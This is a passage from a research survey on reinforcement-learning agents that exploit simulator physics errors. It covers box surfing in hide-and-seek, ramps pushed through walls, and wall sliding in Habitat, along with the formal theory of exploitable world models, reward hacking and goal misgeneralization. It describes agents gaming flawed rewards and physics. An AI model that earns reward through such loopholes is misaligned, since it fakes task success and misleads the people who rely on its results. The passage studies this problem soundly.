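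**Box surfing.** After 380 million games, the seekers found a way around the locked ramps. They brought a box to a ramp at the edge of the play area and climbed the ramp onto the box. Then they grabbed the box beneath them and moved, and it carried them to the hiders' fort, where they jumped in.

This worked because an agent moves by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it is on the ground. On the floor, that force stands in for legs or wheels pushing backwards against the ground. A person standing on a box can push only against the box, so the forces between them cancel and the two don't glide away together. The simulated force comes from outside the seeker and the box, so it can move them both.

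Baker and colleagues' description of box surfing suggests that the engine calculated the physics correctly and that the fault lay in the movement controls, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues do not report fixing the fault. The hiders learned to counter surfing by locking every box before they built a fort, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues had expected the agents' progress to end with locking ramps. They present six stages as evidence of growing complexity, and the last two, surfing and the defence against it, depend on a force that could not exist.

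**Ramps through walls.** The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at a particular angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This exploit comes from how the engine handles contact. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly, and a sustained push can probably hold a ramp partly inside a wall. Once most of the ramp is past the middle of the wall, the shortest way to separate the two is to move the ramp outwards. A corner may make this easier, because two walls push on the ramp in different directions.

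The main version of the game apparently kept this flaw. In a simpler version with a single room, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects out of the play area, which removes the incentive to exploit the flaw but doesn't fix the wall. The seekers also exploited contact physics. Packt Hub reports that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which resembles the block that rebounds faster than it arrived.

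OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the research that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or physics engine. Baker and colleagues left the problem of generating environments without such exploits to future research.

### Two locomotion benchmarks

Simulated walking tasks usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computation and keeps the thrashing after a fall from lowering the estimated value of the good steps before it. Batra and colleagues wanted to know what would happen without the rule. Their algorithm, which they present in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), looks for a collection of good policies that behave differently from one another. They measured the fraction of each attempt that each leg spent touching the ground. The algorithm then searched for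 fast, stable and efficient movement across the range of these values.

Without the height rule, the simulated humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself forward with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground, though a value of zero for both feet had seemed impossible for a walking robot. Batra and colleagues described the motion to Dharna and colleagues as "kind of like it's gliding on the ground".

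Dharna and colleagues group this case with exploits of bugs in hand-built engines, but it is better evidence of what a missing constraint allows than of errors in the simulated physics. Batra and colleagues describe no bug, and a person can also shuffle along on their hips. The simulated ground may have been too slippery, but they attribute the gliding to the rule they removed. Their algorithm was also looking for policies with little foot contact, so the result does not show that an agent rewarded only for speed would have learned to move this way.

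The second example is the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied automatic tuning to agents that learn a model of their environment and use its predictions to choose actions. The tuning adjusts settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that these agents are especially sensitive to their settings. Changing the settings during training, instead of fixing them at the start, improved performance further.

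The tuned half-cheetah became well known for exploiting its simulator. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, calls its behaviour "quite a flashy solution" in his Interconnects post *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. The post includes another researcher's reply about AIs "breaking their simulations" but doesn't identify the error in the engine, so readers can learn little about the physics from this case.

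The half-cheetah case is useful for understanding tuning, which searches for settings under which training earns more reward. If exploiting an engine error earns more than running, tuning will favour the settings that lead the agent to the error, and a researcher who sees only the score will conclude that the new settings are better. The half-cheetah agent planned with a learned model, but its score came from the hand-built engine, so a trick that worked only in the learned model would have earned nothing. The learned model had probably captured the engine's error well enough for the agent to exploit it when planning.

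### Overlapping parts in robot assembly

Tang and colleagues met this problem in a task that required accurate physics. They trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to push pegs 8 to 16 millimetres wide into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. Their general training methods worked well enough for picking up and carrying parts, but the resulting policies succeeded at insertion only about 12% of the time, even in the simulator.

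Overlap undermines this task because the clearance is so small. In a hole 0.5 millimetres wider than its peg, the peg can sit at most 0.25 millimetres off centre before it touches the side. If the engine allows 1 millimetre of overlap, the peg can go in while 1.25 millimetres off centre, five times the true tolerance. Tang and colleagues added errors of up to 1 millimetre to the positions the agent observed during training, but an agent that could push the peg through the edge of the hole would have little need to correct for them. The reward also rose as the peg's position and angle approached those of a finished insertion, so an agent could still earn some reward by sinking the peg into solid material if that brought it closer.

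To measure the effect, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 points in and on the peg and recorded how far any of them went into the part with the hole. They trained policies with four methods that treated overlap differently, then ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of five random seeds per method. They counted successes under several limits on overlap, from less than 0.5 millimetres to no limit.

Policies trained without regard to overlap scored below 40% under both the strictest and the loosest limit. So did policies trained with only one correction, either discarding attempts with more than 1 millimetre of overlap or reducing the reward in proportion to its depth. Policies trained with both corrections scored 84.9% to 87.6%.

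The ordinary policies did poorly whether every insertion counted or only clean ones did, so these results don't show that agents learned to succeed by exploiting overlap. A policy that had learned to do so would have scored high on the first measure and low on the second. Overlap seems to have hindered the policies more than it helped them. It may have reinforced movements that earned some reward by pressing into the side of the hole but led away from lining up the peg. Tang and colleagues ran this comparison only in simulation, so it also doesn't show how badly a policy that relied on overlap would have failed with metal pegs.

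### Which exploits were meant to leave the simulator

Of these cases, only the assembly policies were meant for a physical machine. The final versions completed 100 of 120 insertions on a real arm without further training. Tang and colleagues had to deal with overlap between simulated parts because a real peg can't pass through the side of a hole. Similarly, a robot navigating a real building can't rely on sliding along the walls it bumps into.

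The humanoid and the half-cheetah were benchmark robots, which these projects used to compare or demonstrate algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe their hide-and-seek game as a proof of concept for learning skills relevant to people. They tested whether those skills carried over to five other tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites, and agents trained on hide-and-seek did somewhat better than two comparison groups on three of them. But the tests used the same actions, observations and types of object. The unphysical movement force was still available, so the tests could not show whether any skill depended on it.

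Whether an exploit is a failure depends partly on what the simulator is for. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use a game to evaluate a learning algorithm, it does not matter if the agent wins through a loophole, and finding an ingenious one is even a good sign. Exploiting a loophole becomes a problem when someone wants the task done. They also argue that simulator bugs are relevant outside simulators, because the underlying fault is a false assumption that the agent can exploit. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes.

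Lambert makes the related argument that the gap between simulation and reality protects robotics from some of the worst exploits, because a trick that depends on false physics stops working on a real machine. Software that handles email, bank accounts or schedules lacks this protection because it can learn in the same environment where it works. Lambert's point is fair, but a robotics policy may still use all of its training to learn a method that then fails on the real machine.

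### Causing the event that pays

The difference between a dynamics artifact and a visual cue shows up in the value of an action. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return that an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ the return that it can expect from the next state $s'$. Then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

A dynamics artifact changes $P$, and with it the value of an action. When a seeker on top of a box pushes forward, it is likely to reach the fort in the simulator, but under ordinary physics it would stay where it was. With 100 steps left, getting in and keeping a hider in view is worth about +100 to the seeker, ignoring discounting, and staying outside is worth about −100. The timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog* doesn't change $P$, so jumping at the edge of a gap has the same value with or without a timer on the screen. The timer matters only because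 the agent uses it to decide when to jump.

Replaying an agent's actions is one way to tell whether it relied on a visual cue or a physics error. If someone replays the button presses from a successful run of a Sonic level with the timer hidden, Sonic still gets through, because the game is deterministic. If someone replays the surfing seeker's actions in a world without the unphysical force, the box stays put. Changing the box's colour wouldn't stop the surfing, since the error doesn't depend on how anything looks.

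An agent earns no more reward by reading the timer than by watching the ground, but it may earn more by exploiting an error in the simulated physics than by behaving in ways that real physics allows. When it does, training favours the exploit.

Some engine errors work only in certain states, and an agent can learn cues that identify those states. In the hide-and-seek environment, the ramp goes through the wall only in a corner and at the right angle. Suppose the angle has to be within 2 degrees of some ideal value and the ramp could be at any angle across 90 degrees. An agent that pushed ramps into corners without checking the angle would succeed about once in 22 attempts. However, the hide-and-seek agents can observe the position and velocity of every object in view, so a policy can learn that a certain angle near a corner comes before a reward, and learn to turn the ramp to that angle first.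 The agent can then use the error reliably instead of by accident. Similarly, the agent trained in a learned simulator of the game *Doom* learned to respond to the first signs of a fireball by moving in a way that made the fireball disappear.

The angle and the corner are cues that predict reward, but neither is an observation artifact, because both would exist in a real room and the agent would perceive them correctly. In the target setting, the event that followed these cues in simulation would no longer happen. The agent would still drag the ramp to the corner, turn it carefully and push, but the wall would stop it. Until then, the agent would look capable, though its plan would seem odd.

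Such a policy can also look normal most of the time, because it has to earn its reward in ordinary ways in states where the error doesn't work. An assembly policy might line up the peg properly when the peg starts close to the hole, and push it through the edge only when it starts too far off to correct in time. A test that began every trial near the hole would not reveal the problem.

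## Why optimisation finds a simulator's mistakes

Training compares policies by their simulated return, which includes the effect of the simulator's errors. The more policies an optimiser compares, the more likely the highest-scoring one got part of its score from those errors.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose 100 policies would each earn exactly 50 in the target setting, and the simulator scores each one with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will typically be about 75, even though the simulator is right on average and the policies are equally good.

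The extra 25 points follow from the normal distribution. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) shows that the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws lie 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. Cook explains in a related post that, by symmetry, the highest draw lies half that distance above the mean on average. The best of 100 policies therefore looks about 2.51 standard deviations, or 25 points, too good. The best of ten would look about 15 points too good, and the best of a million about 49.

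In *The optimizer's curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that people who rank options by uncertain estimates and take the top one should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they give the expected shortfall for a choice among three options, in units of the error's standard deviation. It is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart.

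Disappointment is thus greatest when the options are equally good, but then the choice among them doesn't affect the true return. Selection does harm when policies differ and the errors are large enough to hide the differences. Suppose that the true returns of the 100 policies also vary, with a standard deviation of 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the winner scores about 35 points above the average policy. On average, half of that lead is real, because true differences account for half the variance in the scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 30 instead, the winner leads by about 79 points, of which only 8 are real, so the less accurate simulator selects a weaker policy despite giving it a higher score.

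Running more simulated attempts would not fix this. It would average out luck within the simulator, such as an unlucky starting position, but a wrong friction coefficient is the same in every attempt. The example exaggerates in one respect, because similar policies tend to share errors. A million slight variations on one gait are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws.

### Simulation optimisation bias

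Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a version of this effect for robot training. They treat the simulator's physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, as uncertain and draw them from a probability distribution. A policy with weights $\theta$ earns an expected return $J(\theta,\xi)$ under parameters $\xi$. The aim is a policy that does well on average over the whole distribution, but training can use only $n$ sampled simulators, so it maximises

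$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

The simulation optimisation bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The first term is the best score that training can reach on its sampled simulators, averaged over all the samples it might receive. The second is the best average return that a single policy can achieve over the whole distribution.

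The bias can't be negative because the first term allows a different policy for every sample, while the second uses one policy for all of them. Muratore and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same step to derive the optimizer's curse and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

A robot will walk on a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or rough. It has three policies to choose from.

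| Policy | Return on slippery floor | Return on rough floor | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short, flat steps | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Long strides | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cautious walk | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The best average score is 70. If training uses one simulated floor, one of the specialists always scores 100, so the bias is 30. With two sampled floors, half the samples contain the same floor twice, and a specialist scores 100. The other half contain one of each, and the cautious walk scores highest, with 70. The average winning score is therefore 85, and the bias is 15. With three floors, the bias falls to 7.5. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected winning score never rises as training adds simulators.

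After deployment, the winner's return drops by more than the bias. With one sampled floor, the specialist scores 100 in training and averages 50 afterwards. The bias accounts for 30 points of that drop. The other 20 are the return lost by not choosing the cautious walk, a loss Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines, a plate that tilts to balance a ball and a cart that keeps a pole upright. Policies trained with a single fixed set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation. On the machines, they failed every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball, out of 40 per policy. Most policies trained on varied parameters worked. These results show that training on one simulator can produce a policy too specialised to transfer, but not that the failed policies had exploited an error in the simulated physics. For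 the plate, the researchers suspect a wrong friction value.

The definition also misses some errors, because it assumes that the real machine is one of the possible draws. Muratore and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee this, and attribute part of the trouble with the cart to effects that their simulator left out, such as wear on a plastic gear. An error that every sampled simulator shares adds nothing to the bias. In hide-and-seek, for example, simulators with many different box weights would all still include the unphysical force that let seekers surf. Training on a large sample of them would bring the measured bias close to zero, but the exploit would remain.

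### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

A more general definition compares any simulator with the true environment. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call an environment's dynamics its transition model. They hold the reward, the starting states and the discount factor fixed and compare two transition models, $T$ for the true environment and $T'$ for the simulator. The pair is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

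$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

where $J_T(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under $T$. In other words, the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order.

Suppose a real robot would get a reward of 80 for walking and 10 for sliding along on hooked legs. A simulator that gives walking 80 and sliding 95 is exploitable, because training in it would favour sliding. One that scores every policy 30 points too low is inaccurate but not exploitable, since training in it would still favour the right policy.

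Model exploitation usually means something an agent does, but the formal definition refers only to the two transition models and the available policies, so it can apply before anyone has trained an agent. It also counts any reversal in how two policies rank, however small. For example, a simulator is exploitable if two gaits earn 80.0 and 80.1 in reality and the simulator swaps those returns.

### Why a reversal almost always exists

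Bhamidipaty and colleagues' main theorem is that an imperfect simulator nearly always contains such a reversal. It applies to every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models (both terms have precise definitions) on any policy set with an open subset.

- A transition model is trivial if every policy earns the same return under it, so that there is nothing to rank.
- Two transition models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.
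- A policy set has an open subset if it includes some policy along with every policy close enough to it, so that each action probability in each state can shift slightly in any direction. The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone qualifies.

The proof uses the gradient of the return, which measures how the return responds to small changes in the policy. For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable action probabilities, $p$ and $q$. Raising $p$ by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the simulated return and 0.03 to the real one. Raising $q$ by 0.01 does nothing in the simulator and adds 0.01 to the real return. Raising $p$ by 0.01 while lowering $q$ by 0.04 therefore raises the simulated return by 0.01 but lowers the real return by 0.01 (0.03 − 0.04), so the policies before and after this step are a reversed pair.

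A small change to the policy can raise the simulated return and lower the real one wherever the gradients of the two returns point in different directions. To rule out such changes, the gradients must point the same way at every policy, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the two models must then be equivalent. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that point the same way throughout a small region do so everywhere. The policies with any given simulated return form a connected region, and the real return can't change along a path within it. The real return therefore depends only on the simulated one and rises with it, so both returns put the policies in the same order.

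Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and for policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. The reversals are therefore not confined to bad or erratic policies that training would discard. If the margin refers to the target setting, two policies that both come within 1 point of the best real return can differ by at most 1 point, so ranking them wrongly loses little real return. If the margin refers to the simulator, two policies within it may have very different real returns.

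The theorem only partly covers neural networks. A network with a million weights can't set its action probabilities independently in a billion states, so the policies it can express don't contain an open subset. The local step still works, because two gradients with respect to the weights can disagree in the same way. But the proof that only equivalent models can have gradients that agree everywhere no longer applies directly.

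### Exploitation and reward hacking

The definition follows an earlier one for faulty rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) compare the proxy reward used in training with the true reward. They call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank the policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant.

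Their proof relies on the return being linear in visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Changing the reward changes only the value of each visit, but changing the physics changes the counts, so that argument fails for simulators and Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the gradient argument instead. Their theorem covers changes to either the reward or the physics and includes the earlier result as a special case.

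They also show that every exploitable pair of transition models has a counterpart in reward hacking. Suppose the walking and sliding policies both run in the true environment, with a new reward that scores each action in each state by how much more often the slider takes it than the walker. The slider then gets a higher return than the walker, whereas under the original reward it gets a lower one. At least for this pair, an error in the simulator's physics can be recast as an error in the reward, with the physics correct. The construction uses the two policies, so it doesn't show an engineer how to repair the simulator.

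The reverse doesn't hold, because changing the reward can alter some policy rankings that changing the physics can't. The paper gives an example with two states and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, the other gives a reward of 1 in the second state, and anything else gives 0. A policy that always picks the rewarded action receives 1 at every step, whichever state the physics leads to. A policy that always picks the other action receives nothing. A third policy uses the same action in both states and scores in between. No transition model can reorder these three policies, but a different reward could.

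Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies helps less with simulators than with rewards. Skalse and colleagues found that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for such a set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues corrected a minor omission in its conditions and showed that no equivalent result holds for transition models. They leave open whether any simple test could certify that a simulator is unexploitable on a finite set of policies.

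### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

Since some reversal is nearly always present, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask how large it can be. They call two transition models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_{T}(\pi) - J_{T}(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') - J_{T'}(\pi) > \varepsilon$$

so that the two models disagree about the ranking and both by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives back the original definition.

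For rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of policies can be reversed by that much as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

They call $H$ the safe horizon. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for discount factor $\gamma$, is the largest possible return and roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter. It is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is in units of return. The model error $\delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to the same outcome.

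With $\varepsilon = 1$ the first term under the root vanishes. For $\delta = 0.01$ the formula gives

$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{4/0.01}}{2} = \frac{2+20}{2} = 11$$

and for $\delta = 0.0001$ it gives $(2+200)/2 = 101$. A simulator that is 100 times as accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. This square-root relationship partly reflects the fixed tolerance, since one point is about 9% of the largest possible return at 11 steps and about 1% at 101. With a tolerance of a tenth of the largest return instead, the same reasoning gives about 12 steps and 1,112 steps, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

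The derivation starts from the most that a single policy's return can differ between the two models. Writing $h$ for the effective horizon, that limit is

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

Suppose the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. The two margins then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Their sum also equals the sum of two differences between the models, one for each policy, and each difference is at most $B$. So $B$ must be greater than $\varepsilon$ for such a reversal to occur. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

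Nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions, because one simple environment reaches the limit. In this environment, an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, after which it earns nothing. In reality, going left is safe and going right leads to the trap with probability 0.01, but the simulator has the two swapped. Over 11 steps, always going left earns 11 in reality and 10 in the simulator, and always going right earns the reverse. The simulator therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

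That environment is wrong about an action the agent may take at every step. In most simulators the worst error will be in a situation the agent meets less often, but $\delta$ does not depend on how often a policy goes there, so one badly modelled corner of a room can set the value for the whole simulator. In deterministic simulators, $\delta$ does not reflect the size of an error either. On a fine grid of positions, a simulator that places the mug one cell from its true position gives probability 1 to an outcome whose true probability is 0, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps. Placing the mug across the room would give the same $\delta$.

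Actual reversals can be much smaller than the formula's upper limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared pairs of models in a three-state environment where the largest possible return was 10. For one exploitable pair, the limit was 8.79 and the largest reversal they found was 0.66. For another, the figures were 8.52 and 4.35. These results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and they leave continuous ones, including most robot simulators, to future work. The horizons are also short for robotics. The ball-balancing plate ran at 500 steps per second, so 101 steps would last a fifth of a second.

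### Whether training reaches the reversed policies

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but it does not give the probability that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. In the example with $p$ and $q$, raising $p$ alone increases the simulated return fastest, and it adds three times as much to the real return. An agent that followed the simulator's gradient from there would improve in reality too, even though a harmful step was available.

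Real performance tends to suffer later in training. For example, a robot might have 100 seconds to cover as much ground as possible. In the simulator it slides at 3 metres per second and steps at 1, but on a real floor it slides at 1 and steps at 3. The robot begins by standing still, and training adds whatever raises the simulated distance fastest, which is three seconds of sliding for every second of stepping. Eventually the robot is moving for the full 100 seconds, 75 of them sliding, and covers 250 metres in simulation and 150 in reality. From then on, the only way to gain simulated distance is to replace stepping with sliding. Training ends with the robot sliding the whole time, covering 300 metres in simulation and 100 in reality.

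*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes when optimising a proxy reward begins to do harm. Training improves both the proxy and the true reward until it reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve, then turns to follow that boundary in a direction that may lower the true reward. This harm is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, and more likely under greater optimisation pressure. The analysis assumes that the reward is faulty but the environment is correct. False physics also changes what policies appear able to achieve, so the boundary itself is wrong and the result applies only by analogy.

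Whether the sliding robot is a failure depends on the standard. By the reversed-ranking definition, the simulator is exploitable because it ranks the final policy above the one that covered 150 real metres. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter test, which counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than some base policy. By this test, the robot is not a failure if the base policy is standing still, but it is if the engineer already had a controller that covered 120 metres. Comparison with an existing controller is usually more useful for deciding whether to deploy a robot.

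The length of training matters most when the simulator's errors are rare and large. In the example with normally distributed errors, going from 100 policies to a million only doubled the overestimate. Suppose instead that one policy in a million uses a trick that scores far higher than any other policy. A search that tries 100 policies at random has a 0.01% chance of finding it, and one that tries ten million is almost certain to. Unlike random search, reinforcement learning builds on any trick that has earned reward once. But the hide-and-seek seekers still needed about 380 million games to discover box surfing, so a team that stopped after 100 million would not have seen it.

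*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reports a hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly. They therefore proposed searching for controllers that balance performance against the likelihood of transfer.

The learning method probably matters too. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that methods which improve the policy using gradients through a learned simulator can be highly efficient but are more vulnerable to the simulator's errors. These methods adjust the policy according to how the simulator predicts each action will change the outcome, even where that prediction is wrong. An agent that only collects rewards from rollouts has to encounter an error by chance before it can learn to exploit it.

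In learned simulators, the places where agents exploit errors may be fairly predictable. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, accept that exploitation is essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but say that in practice it concentrates where the model is uncertain because it had little training data. In their maze example, an imagined route passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. An agent that stayed on well-recorded paths might never meet such a wall, but an agent trained to reach the goal quickly gains the most from the shortcut.

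There is some evidence that agents can avoid exploiting a model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents an agent that plans by gradient ascent through a learned model, the kind of method that the survey considers most exposed to this problem. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the model's predicted returns were close to the returns the agent actually earned, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which lets the agent correct for errors. It acknowledges that the models for other tasks may be less accurate. The comparison also covers only situations that the trained agent visited, so the model could still have greatly overestimated the returns of some untried behaviour.

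## What happens when the agent leaves the simulator

When a trained policy starts work in its target setting, any artifact it relied on disappears or changes, and the policy can fail in two ways. It may break down, for example by getting stuck against a wall. Or it may still avoid obstacles and find its way, but use those skills to pursue a goal nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization. They think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can steer itself into arbitrarily bad situations.

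Suppose three policies all solve a maze with a fixed start and a fixed exit. The first has memorised the sequence of moves and wanders at random if it starts anywhere else. The second can reach the exit's training location from any square, but still goes there after someone moves the exit. The third finds the exit wherever it is. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish such policies. It compares how probable a path would be if the policy were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the policy were following a fixed rule that reacts only to the square in front of it. A path counts as goal misgeneralization if goal-seeking explains it better and the reward is low.

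On scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the walker heading for the old exit was seeking a goal, and about 7% for the walker that had memorised its moves. The calculation needs a list of every goal the policy might have, and it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. In practice, researchers separate the goal from the cue and watch where the agent goes.

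### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Habitat is a simulator of building interiors in which agents learn to navigate from camera images. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues used it to study a simple task in which the agent starts in an unfamiliar place and receives the direction and distance to a goal. The agent can turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps.

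When an agent walked into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Many simulators and game engines do this by default because it makes control smoother for human players. The agents learned to exploit it. An agent already touching an obstacle could push forward and end up further along, and Habitat measured only the straight line between its old and new positions, even if that line passed through the obstacle. Some measured routes were therefore shorter than the shortest possible one. The kind of real robot that Kadian and colleagues used has bump sensors that make it stop on contact.

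A robot without bump sensors might well scrape along a wall, so the artifact is partly a missing safety rule and not only false physics.

To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents for 500 million steps each, varying their sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour images) and the simulator settings used for training. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three arrangements and scanned each one to make a replica in Habitat. Each agent then made five trips through each arrangement, repeating each trip three times, both in the replica and on a real robot. The 810 runs, half of them real, took about 40 hours of robot time.

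The table shows the agents' average efficiency score. A failed trip scores zero, and a successful trip scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Each row averages three agents, one for each type of sensor. The last two columns come from a separate test in simulated scans of furnished homes, offices and other buildings.

| Training settings | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | Real room | Other buildings, sliding on | Other buildings, sliding off |
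|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sliding, no motor noise | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| No sliding, half noise | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No sliding, full noise | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The agents that trained with sliding did as well on the real robot as the best of the other two groups, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The clearest sign that these agents depended on sliding comes from the scanned buildings, where they lost 44% of their score when the researchers turned sliding off, compared with 20% and 34% for the other groups. Nobody ran the robot in those buildings. The agents that trained with sliding were also the only ones that trained without motor noise, so their larger loss may not be due to sliding alone.

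### What a correlation with reality can show

Kadian and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a simulator can tell a researcher which of two agents will do better on a robot. They measured this with the Pearson correlation between simulated scores $y_i$ and real scores $x_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation between agents' scores in simulation and in the real world is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 if they show no linear trend. Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, which let agents slide along walls after hitting them, the correlation was 0.18 for success rates and 0.603 for efficiency scores. A test of every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of motor noise found the best match with no sliding and no noise, where the correlations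 were 0.844 and 0.875. The competition settings had no noise either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later turned it off for this reason.

The change affected only the simulated test, not the agents or their real scores, so the higher correlation means that the simulator had become a better predictor of real performance.

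The new figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings that best matched these nine agents and did not check them on new ones. Nine agents is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The starting figure of 0.18 was low partly because nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in the simulator, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

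Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. A simulator that gave every policy half its real score would have a correlation of exactly 1. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation to produce training data, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones, but the comparison between policies came out the same.

Nor does the Pearson correlation directly measure whether the ranking is right. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which deals with robot policies that take both images and written instructions, warns that it can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates. An alternative is the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains. For each policy, it finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, takes the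 largest real difference in score among them, and averages these differences over all policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{j\,\in\,W_i} |x_i - x_j|$$

where $W_i$ is the set of policies wrongly ordered relative to policy $i$, and a policy with no such errors contributes zero. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little. Applied to the efficiency scores of the nine Habitat agents, the measure falls from about 0.11 with sliding to about 0.04 without it. The number of wrongly ordered pairs, out of 36, fell from nine to five. Most of the original errors involved two agents that trained with sliding. They tied for second place in the simulator and came fourth and sixth in reality.

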